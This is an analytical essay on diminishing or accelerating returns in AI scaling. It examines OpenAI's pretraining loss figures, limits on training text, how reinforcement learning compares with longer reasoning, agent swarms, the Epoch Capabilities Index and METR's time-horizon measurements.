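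So the change of tokenizer may hide some real progress around 2024, but it doesn't explain why the loss barely moved between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which both came after the change. Another new tokenizer would be a poor explanation for the fall in 2026. To produce the whole drop from 0.888 to 0.761, it would have to use about 17% more tokens for the same code, which would make the models slower and more expensive to run.

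Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies with different tokenizers compare *bits per byte* instead:

bits per byte = (loss / ln 2) × (number of tokens / number of bytes)

If tokens average four bytes each, a loss of 0.761 is 0.761 / 0.693 / 4 ≈ 0.27 bits per byte. A file has the same number of bytes whichever tokenizer is used, so models can be compared fairly in bits per byte on the same test text.

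OpenAI also admits that its held-out sample is small. That makes each value less certain, but OpenAI tested every model on the same code, so an unusually hard passage should raise all the values together. A bigger worry is that code may not represent text in general. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built *Paloma*, a benchmark covering many kinds of text, because they did not want to assume that perplexity on one kind carries over to others. OpenAI concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of its oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what they were trained on. Training data could also make the newest models look better than they are. If OpenAI put more code into its training data for 2026, the loss on code would fall by more than the loss on other text. The newer models' training data may also cover software libraries that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-4.

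Ord, who wrote about the poor returns built into scaling laws, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts it but says it is possible. Several facts count against a pure artefact. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same test, between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so models from outside OpenAI can also reach this range. OpenAI also did not choose the measure after seeing the 2026 results. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre training GPT 4 5*, loss on held-out data was already the core metric for the team that built GPT-4.5, although the sample may have changed since. 日本時事新聞 describes a research report of 10 November in which OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity were better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. All of this evidence comes from OpenAI or its close partner Microsoft, and nobody independent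 has repeated the measurement.

Even if the figures are accurate, they do not cover reinforcement learning, and a lower loss does not guarantee a better product. GPT-5 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5, and outside estimates suggest it also took less training compute, yet OpenAI marketed it as a major advance. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest loss of any model OpenAI had released, but Willison (2026) described its reception as mixed and noted that it scored a little below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks.

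Pachocki argues that lower loss brings new abilities, and his main example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year, and important results began to arrive when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. thezvi accepts the account but points out that everything else was improving at the same time, including the computing power used at inference. The chart shows a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, as solved at GPT-6.2 Astra's level. 日本時事新聞 notes that the chart doesn't name the problem. In September OpenAI had announced a result on one of them, the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, for which it ran about 10,000 copies of an internal model as agents. The institute that awards the prize considers a solution only after it has been published for two years and is generally accepted by mathematicians.

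The chart also can't show that scale produced the improvement. Pachocki attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. He doesn't separate the effects of research and compute, which makes the earlier statements harder to judge because several of them were about scaling alone.

### How the statements compare with the data

OpenAI's figures test claims about OpenAI directly and claims about other companies only by analogy. The table's evidence on overall progress is that models kept improving on independent tests throughout the flat period.

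| Statement | About pretraining | About overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, March 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | Wrong in the short term | Wrong |
| The Information, November 2024: Orion is a small step | Right | No claim |
| Sutskever, November 2024: pretraining has plateaued | Right for about a year | Right to look elsewhere for gains |
| Marcus, November 2024: diminishing returns for "pure scaling" | Undecided without compute figures | No clear claim |
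| Altman, November 2024: there is no wall | Too vague | Right |
| Amodei, late 2024: it could stop at any time | Too vague | Too vague |
| OpenAI, August 2025: GPT-5 is a significant leap | No support from the loss | Depends on gains from reinforcement learning |
| Google, November 2025: a large gain in Gemini 3 | Plausible, but Google published no loss | Right |
| Sutskever, November 2025: back to an age of research | Partly right | Too vague |
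| Pachocki, April 2026: two slow years, large gains ahead | Right on both | Right about the gains ahead |

Marcus published his 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", just before one of the largest falls in loss in the series. Anyone who took the title as a forecast would have been wrong within a year. But Marcus was arguing mainly that deep learning was unreliable and lacked understanding, and loss figures can't settle that.

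Later data support the anonymous employees quoted in the Orion report. The loss fell by 0.037 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, half as much as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The employees had compared the gain with the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which was presumably larger still because GPT-3 is older and presumably weaker than GPT-3.5. Their remark about coding is a useful warning that lower loss doesn't always mean better performance, since GPT-4.5 predicted code better than any earlier OpenAI model but was not necessarily better at writing it.

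The table shows the plateau Sutskever described. OpenAI's mainstream models went from 0.904 when he spoke to 0.888 thirteen months later. If he meant a lasting limit, though, he was wrong. His later remark about an age of research came just before the steepest improvement in the series. That timing seems to count against him, but Pachocki credits research for part of the improvement.

Altman had access to OpenAI's internal results when he denied that there was a wall. The best model OpenAI had released by then was only 0.009 better than GPT-4, so his denial was a poor description of recent pretraining. It was a good forecast if he meant that nothing would block progress for long, but he gets little credit because he never said whether he was describing recent results or predicting future ones.

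Pachocki's April forecast was specific enough to check, and he knew what OpenAI was training. His new forecast is only partly testable. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace of the past 11 months, the internal model's successors would reach 0.70 in about three months. But he says he doesn't know what the capabilities will be, so almost any impressive result could count. He also says that progress on the measure will slow as models approach the unknown floor, while each small gain will mean more. That may be true, but it would let OpenAI describe a future stall as a success.

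### The shortage of text

In December 2024 Sutskever gave the best-known explanation for a plateau when he told NeurIPS, the largest academic conference on machine learning, that developers had run out of internet text. In *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, an interview published by Lee, Dean Ball summarised the talk, which he had watched, as a claim that the pretraining era was ending. Nathan Lambert, who trains models at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, corrected him, pointing out that Sutskever had said pretraining *as we know it* was ending. The narrower claim is easier to defend because developers can go on pretraining with other kinds of data or better methods.

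Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, who made the standard estimates of how much text there is, forecast in 2022 that developers would probably exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and forecast that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The date moved partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to work about as well as books and other edited text. Developers can also reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over a dataset worked nearly as well as the same amount of new text.

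At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. This would take 6 × (1.5 × 10¹³) × (3 × 10¹⁴) = 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 46,000 times Chinchilla's compute. In practice, developers reach the limit with less compute, because they train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to serve. At 200 tokens per parameter, training would use all 300 trillion tokens at 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a tenth as much compute.

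Epoch's corrected Chinchilla formula also gives an idea of what the remaining text is worth:

| Training tokens | Extra loss from limited data |
|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 0.075 |
| 15 trillion (about what DeepSeek-V3 used) | 0.032 |
| 300 trillion (the estimated stock) | 0.011 |

By the formula, going from Chinchilla's dataset to DeepSeek's lowers the loss by about 0.044, and going from there to the whole stock of text lowers it by only another 0.021. This extrapolates far beyond the experiments the formula is based on, but if it is even roughly right, ordinary text would lose most of its value for improving models well before it ran out.

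*Synthetic data*, meaning text that a model writes for training other models, has added to the supply of training data. Alibaba said in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as the previous generation, and that older Qwen models had written some of the material on mathematics and code. SemiAnalysis's account of Claude 3.5 Opus describes using a large model's output to improve a smaller one. But people who spoke to The Information in 2024 complained that synthetic data made new models resemble the old ones that had written it. Developers publish too little about their training data for outsiders to work out how much of the improvement in 2026 came from synthetic data.

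More of the same text probably doesn't explain that improvement. According to the formula, only about 3% of the loss is above the floor for a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, while loss on code fell by 14% between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Code may leave more room for improvement than web text does, but a difference that large suggests that OpenAI changed more than the amount of text.

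The leading developers no longer say how much text they use, so Epoch's 2022 forecast that it would run out may have been right. Pretraining kept improving, though many people had concluded from the forecast that improvement would stop once the text ran out. OpenAI's loss fell fastest in 2026, just after the forecast date. Epoch's later forecast gives a range that runs to 2032, so it is too early to judge that one.

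## Returns to reinforcement learning and to longer reasoning

OpenAI's models improved a great deal between 2023 and late 2025 while their pretraining loss barely changed. Much of that improvement came from two newer uses of compute, RL training and longer reasoning. In longer reasoning, the trained model writes out its working before it answers, sometimes over many thousands of tokens. RL training is a one-time expense for the developer, but reasoning adds to the cost of every answer, and ten times as many tokens take roughly ten times the compute.

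### How to read a logarithmic compute axis

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published a pair of charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. One chart plots accuracy against RL training compute, the other against the compute used for reasoning. In both, the points lie close to a straight line, which looks like steady progress. But the horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart means:

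score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here a is the score with one unit of compute, and b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. If a is 20% and b is 30 points, the model needs 10 units to score 50% and 100 units to score 80%. The first 30-point gain takes 9 extra units, and the second takes another 90.

Gaining g points requires multiplying compute by 10^(g/b), where b is the slope in points per tenfold increase in compute. Halving the slope squares this multiplier, so two lines that look fairly similar can require vastly different amounts of compute for the same gain.

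Toby Ord made the same complaint about charts of scaling laws and repeats it in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. The complaint is fair, but logarithmic charts also have a legitimate use. If a developer's compute grows by the same factor every year, a straight line on a logarithmic chart means equal progress every year, though this no longer holds once the compute budget stops growing.

### Ord's comparison of RL with reasoning

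In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's charts to compare the two methods. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord judged that both o1 charts covered a factor of almost exactly 100 in compute. He then checked the result against a chart that OpenAI showed at the launch of o3. That chart covers a longer range of RL training and uses a different version of AIME.

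| Chart | Compute multiplied by | Change in score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, longer reasoning | 100 | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, RL training | 100 | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL training | 10,000 | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

The slope for RL training is about half the slope for longer reasoning. Ten times more RL training adds about 16.5 points, and a model can get the same gain from 10^(16.5/30) ≈ 3.5 times as many reasoning tokens, which Ord rounds to 3. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the reasoning or, by his rule, 10,000 times the RL training. The unrounded slopes in the table give 4,300 and 7,400 times, so his figure is accurate only to within a factor of about two.

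Ord then argued that the cost of scaling up RL depends on its share of all training compute. If that share is s, using ten times as much RL multiplies the total by 1 + 9s. At a share of 1%, the total rises by only 9%, a small increase for a gain that would otherwise triple the cost of every answer. At a share of 50%, the total is multiplied by 5.5. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart, again without numbers, suggesting that Grok 4 had reached about that share. Ord concluded that cheap gains from RL were nearly over, and that further progress from this method would mostly require more reasoning tokens and so higher running costs.

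Even on his own figures, a heavily used model could justify more RL. Suppose pretraining and RL each took one unit of compute. Ten times as much RL would take 9 extra units. If the model could then reach the same scores with a third of the tokens, the developer would save two-thirds of its inference compute. That saving would exceed the extra training compute if lifetime inference would otherwise have taken more than 13.5 units.

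### Replies to Ord

The main published reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers. It disputes the 10,000-fold figure because Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts with unlabelled axes. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when it developed o1 and o3, because RL was then a small part of training costs.

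Ord's other checks are weaker evidence than they seem. He found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times the RL training. This is decent evidence, since OpenAI's loss figures for the two models are nearly the same (0.904 and 0.902), so pretraining probably explains little of the difference. He also found that o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two tests, which he noted would fit another tenfold increase in RL. But OpenAI never published the size of the increase, and GPT-5 had a slightly lower pretraining loss than o3, so the comparison can't confirm the rule.

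Ord's exchange rate can't hold for every task either. If it did, a version of Grok 4 with 10,000 times less RL could match the finished model by reasoning for 100 times as long. A model with little RL tends to stop making progress long before that. Epoch AI points out that RL also lets a model do some tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of reasoning. So the exchange rate applies at most to problems that the model can solve both with and without the extra RL.

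Epoch also objects that high running costs don't last, since the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Ord's wider conclusion, that longer reasoning was the only form of compute scaling left, has held up less well than his calculations. It assumed that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than at any earlier time on record.

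### Public experiments on RL scaling

The best public evidence on how RL scales comes from Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one chip running for one hour, to compare training recipes and find a formula that predicts the results. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), gives the formula as:

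score = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- r₀ is the score before RL training, and C is the RL compute.
- A is the ceiling that the score approaches as compute grows.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how sharply the score rises around that point.

Two hypothetical recipes illustrate how the curve behaves. Both start at 20% and have B = 1. The quick recipe has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point at 1,000 GPU-hours. The slow recipe has a ceiling of 70% and reaches its halfway point at 5,000 GPU-hours.

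| GPU-hours | Quick recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.6% | 21.0% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 28.3% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 53.3% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 67.6% |

From 100 to 10,000 GPU-hours, the quick recipe gains 16.4 points with each tenfold increase, so its three results form a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Extending the line would give a prediction of 73% at 100,000 GPU-hours, well above the ceiling. A developer that stopped testing at 10,000 GPU-hours would also choose the worse recipe. According to the survey, this trade-off occurs in practice, since longer answers and larger training batches raise the ceiling but make early training less efficient.

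To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours and a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters for 50,000. The extended runs closely followed the curves extrapolated from earlier training. Scores on the 2024 AIME, whose problems were not in the training set, also rose consistently.

This is a good result, but on a small scale. Grok 4's data centre had 200,000 chips and could supply 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour. The ceiling also depends on the model and recipe. The mixture-of-experts model matched the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute and then surpassed it, so a developer that hits a ceiling can raise it by starting from a better model.

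The experiments therefore support part of Ord's case, since returns do flatten when a developer keeps everything else fixed, but they also weaken his estimate. Epoch notes that the team's recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used RL method, on comparable tests. If OpenAI doubled the 16.5 points in its o1 chart to 33, ten times more RL would give the same gain as using about 13 times as many reasoning tokens, instead of 3.5. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did. Later public work examines the parts of the RL budget. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), for example, covers the compute spent generating answers for the scoring program to grade.

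### What happens when models get more tokens

Outsiders can measure the returns to longer reasoning directly, because they can buy access to a finished model and vary its reasoning budget. At the UK AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues did this for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They ran three generations each of Anthropic's Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also included existing results from two cybersecurity tests, one covering ten models and the other five.

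Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the text grew too long for a model to hold, the software replaced earlier parts with a summary. On the five main benchmarks, models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The software marked each answer right or wrong in only half the attempts.

The team called a curve flat if the last doubling of the budget brought gains at a rate below one point per tenfold increase:

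rate = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

A rise from 60.0% to 60.4% in the last doubling is a rate of 0.4 / 0.301 = 1.3 points per tenfold increase, so it counts as still rising. The table's gain per tenfold increase comes from the team's average gains between the usual budget and the full one.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Full budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still rising at full budget |
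|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None of six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | Mixed |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | One or two of six |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | Mostly newer ones |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All six |
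| Capture-the-flag (hacking puzzles) | | 50 million | | | All ten |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | | 100 million | | | Three of five |

The gain on TerminalBench was modest, as McFadyen and colleagues say, at 1.3 points for nearly 3 million extra tokens, but their full budget was only 1.4 times the usual one. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores were rising faster on TerminalBench than on Humanity's Last Exam, though the rate is uncertain because it rests on such a short stretch of the curve. Scores clearly flattened on HealthBench, where more than 600 times the usual budget added almost nothing.

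A model's curve can flatten because the model has run out of ability or because it has little of the task left to complete. On The Last Ones, a 32-step sequence, the oldest and newest of the five models both levelled off. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

The scoring somewhat overstates the benefit of longer reasoning. The team counted a problem as solved if any submission was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the software told models whether they were right and 9 when it didn't. A customer with a question nobody has answered yet wouldn't have that feedback. The FrontierMath result is also fragile because the team used only 12 problems, so each is worth more than 8 points.

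The comparison between generations is also relevant to Ord's argument. Newer models solved more problems on every benchmark compared, and usually solved them more reliably, but they used significantly fewer tokens on only four of six. So the extra training made new problems solvable on more benchmarks than it reduced the tokens needed for old ones, which supports Epoch's objection to treating RL and reasoning as interchangeable. The newer models may also have had better pretraining, so the study doesn't show that RL alone caused the gains.

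### Returns to many agents in parallel

Developers can also use inference compute to run many copies of a model at once. In the simplest version, the copies work independently and a checker picks out a correct answer. If each copy succeeds with probability p, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1%, at least one of ten copies succeeds about 10% of the time, and at least one of a hundred about 63%. If p is zero, adding copies doesn't help. The newer version is a team, or *swarm*, whose members exchange messages and divide up the work.

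The futurist Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that adding agents mostly makes work faster, with very rapidly diminishing returns on harder problems. He was criticizing forecasts in which millions of AI researchers improve AI faster and faster. One such model assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, and another assumes that doubling research labour speeds up software progress about 2.6 times. Naam thinks the experiments fit a logarithmic curve or something flatter, though he says he would like more data. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the related point that forecasters need to know how much research effort people or machines can use at once, as well as how much they can produce.

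Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 5.5 support him. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to 10. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up with more time.

OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for its Navier–Stokes result, but the result is weaker evidence for using large numbers of agents than it looks. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, and that the company hadn't run the comparison because of the cost. He gave most of the credit to the model and said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent."

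Ord estimates that the speed of a swarm of N GPT-5.6 Sol agents grows as N^λ, with λ between 0.5 and 0.7. Ten times as many agents would then work 3 to 5 times as fast. If the same rule applied to the Navier–Stokes run, which took 88 hours, a single agent would have needed between one and about six years. A speed-up that large matters even if the swarm can't solve anything one agent couldn't solve eventually.

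Some of the evidence against Naam is weaker than it first appears. *Agensh* (2026) reports average scores on five large software tasks of 19.3% with one agent, 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. The gain per doubling of agents was 0.5 points at first, then 2.9, then 1.1, which doesn't match a curve that flattens from the start. On one task, going from 128 agents to 1,024 added 4.1 points. But every team had the same six hours, so the larger ones could use far more compute, and a single agent with more time might have caught up. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that many gains from multiple agents come from using more tokens. Anthropic's research tool, for example, uses 3.75 times as many tokens with several agents as with one.

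Two studies from November 2026 deal with that problem by matching budgets. *s³* (2026) used RL to train agents together, and on two tasks they beat the best result from the same number of agents working alone. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared ways of organising up to 100 agents. On all four tasks where the researchers tried one big team, its score fell as it grew from 64 agents to 100, much as Naam would expect. But ten separate teams of ten beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks. On average, teams outperformed independent agents by 10% with 10 agents and by 27% with 100. On one task, a difficult mathematical formalisation, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0.

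Teams can therefore do better than lone agents with the same compute, at least on some tasks, and part of the flattening that Naam describes comes from organising agents badly. His doubts about millions of agents still stand, because no published experiment comes close to that number. The advantage of teams could also fade. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites a comparison of 260 set-ups in which coordination helped less as the single agent got stronger. In its own agent organisations, the number of messages grew faster than the number of agents, and code output grew more slowly than the number of agents.

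### What outsiders can infer when RL compute is secret

Developers publish very little about RL compute, and the few clues vary enormously. *Questions about the Future of AI*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, cites a statement by Amodei that developers were spending only about $1 million on RL in early 2025, when a base model cost hundreds of millions. By July, xAI's chart suggested that RL took about as much compute as pretraining. Neither figure shows what share of compute OpenAI or Google devoted to RL.

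It is tempting to work backwards from results. Suppose two models have the same pretraining, and the older one needs three times as many tokens to match the newer one. The increase in RL compute would be:

RL multiplier = 3^(slope for reasoning / slope for RL)

The answer is 9 if the reasoning slope is twice the RL slope, as Ord found for o1, and 3 if better methods have since made the slopes equal. An outsider who doesn't know how efficient a company's RL has become can't tell which case applies.

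Outsiders can safely draw some narrower conclusions. When two models have the same pretraining loss, as GPT-4o and o1 do, testing both with the same number of output tokens separates what the newer one learned in later training from what it gains by writing more. The hardware a company owns also sets an upper limit on its RL compute. But to measure the returns to RL, outsiders would need scores from several points in one training run and the compute used up to each point. OpenAI published such scores in its o1 and o3 charts but removed the compute figures.

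## Measuring capability progress from outside

Developers keep most of what goes into a model secret, but anyone who can buy access can measure what it does. Comparing models released years apart is harder. A test stops being useful once every new model scores close to 100%, and older models would have scored near zero on a test that is hard for today's models. The usual solution is to combine many tests into one scale.

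### How Epoch's index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single number. It began with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The scores come from Epoch's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks. Epoch assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

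expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

- A is the model's ability, which becomes its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the ability at which a model would score 50%.
- s is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise around that point.

A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. A model rates highly if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if highly rated models do badly on it. The program can estimate both at once because many models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

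Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2. On the easier one, an old model scores 50% and a middle one 88%, which the formula converts to a gap of 10 points. On the harder one, the middle model scores 12% and a new one 50%, which is another 10 points. The new model is therefore 20 points ahead of the old one, even though the two have no benchmark in common.

The units are arbitrary. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the expected benchmark scores unchanged, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also refits the whole statistical model when new results arrive, which can slightly change the estimated abilities of older AI models.

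Near the top of a benchmark, the curve is almost flat, so a small difference in score can mean a large difference in ability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with a simplified version of the index. A model that scored 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier would get an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a model that scored 95% would get 176, give or take 4.

A single number also hides differences between skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't represent both results.

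### The November 2026 revision

On 4 November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry changed how Epoch calculates the index (*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, 2026). The old method found one best set of values, then estimated a range around each value. A Bayesian method starts from stated assumptions and uses the scores to work out how probable different sets of values are, so Epoch can give the probability that one model is better than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

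The revision moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so it doesn't change the history much. The new probabilities still depend on the formula and the choice of benchmarks. They also depend on how perfect scores are handled, which Tim H (2026) criticised in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Under the formula, only a model of infinite ability would score 100%, so whoever fits the curve has to lower perfect scores slightly. With a slope of 0.2, entering a perfect score as 99% puts the model 23 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and entering it as 99.9% puts it almost 35 points above. Results on other benchmarks pull the estimate back, but the choice matters more as perfect scores become common.

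### The trend and the compute behind it

| Released | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 129 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 143 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

The last two scores come from the revised method. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Fable 5.2 is above Epoch's earlier trend. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the score rose by about 19 points a year, but a rate calculated up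 to a record score tends to look fast, and Bogaart and colleagues warn that Fable's score is a single data point.

The index measures the combined effect of everything a developer does, so it can rise without any improvement in pretraining, as it did by 14 points from GPT-4o to o1.

A rising index doesn't refute diminishing returns either, because compute that grows by the same factor every year can hide them, as it can on a logarithmic chart. To judge returns, outsiders have to divide the rise in the index by the growth in compute, measured in tenfold increases:

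points per tenfold increase = yearly rise in ECI / log₁₀(yearly growth factor of compute)

| Yearly rise in ECI | Compute multiplied by | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 3 | 29 |
| 14 | 4 | 23 |
| 14 | 5 | 20 |

If compute tripled in one year and grew fivefold in the next, the index could rise by 14 points both times while the return fell by almost a third. Those growth factors are realistic, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in spending on compute at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Spending is only a rough proxy for training compute, though, because chips get cheaper and much of the money pays for serving customers. A proper comparison needs each model's training compute, including RL, and its reasoning budget during the tests. It would also have to allow for better training methods, which can raise the index without extra compute.

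METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Using Anthropic's own capability index, it found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but called that share very uncertain. It also said that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

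Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), is more doubtful. He cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, and adds that Anthropic was partly catching up. Epoch's scores support his second point. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 was almost 6 points behind GPT-5, so about a fifth of the 30-point rise from Opus 4.1 to Fable 5.2 only brought Anthropic level with GPT-5. The public can't settle the disagreement about inputs, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

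### METR's time horizon

METR also publishes a measure with more natural units, the length of task that a model can complete. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It isn't how long the model works, and it gives little information about reliability. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in spring 2026, and Naam's copy of the chart gives 4 hours for an 80% success rate. If the horizon were exactly 16 hours, k would be 1, and the model would complete a 64-hour task only 20% of the time.

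METR can locate the horizon only if its collection includes enough tasks on both sides of it. By 2026 the best models were completing most of the tasks, and few tasks were longer than 16 hours. If a collection has only five tasks of a given length, one extra success can raise the success rate from 40% to 60%, which moves that length from beyond the horizon to within it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. This limit on measurement doesn't show that the models had stopped improving or that they could complete tasks of any length.

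Some forecasters fill the gap with the ECI. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to the four months that METR's chart had shown. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index in a similar way to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This assumes that a relationship found on shorter tasks also holds for much longer ones.

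METR has since added tasks that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes as far longer and more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements on 20 November. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker where the work required judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL training works best where a program can check the answer, so benchmarks made of such tasks probably overstate how useful models are in other work.

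### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gave outsiders a different kind of evidence, based on the tasks that OpenAI's researchers give to coding agents. It estimates how long each task would take a person and how often agents finish it without help. OpenAI updated the figures in November.

Agents' success varies with the kind of work. They completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for serving models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement could come from changes in what researchers delegate. If half the assignments were monitoring and half were writing serving code, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring rose to three-quarters of the work, the rate would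 rise to about 66% even if the model hadn't improved. The success rate could also understate progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve.

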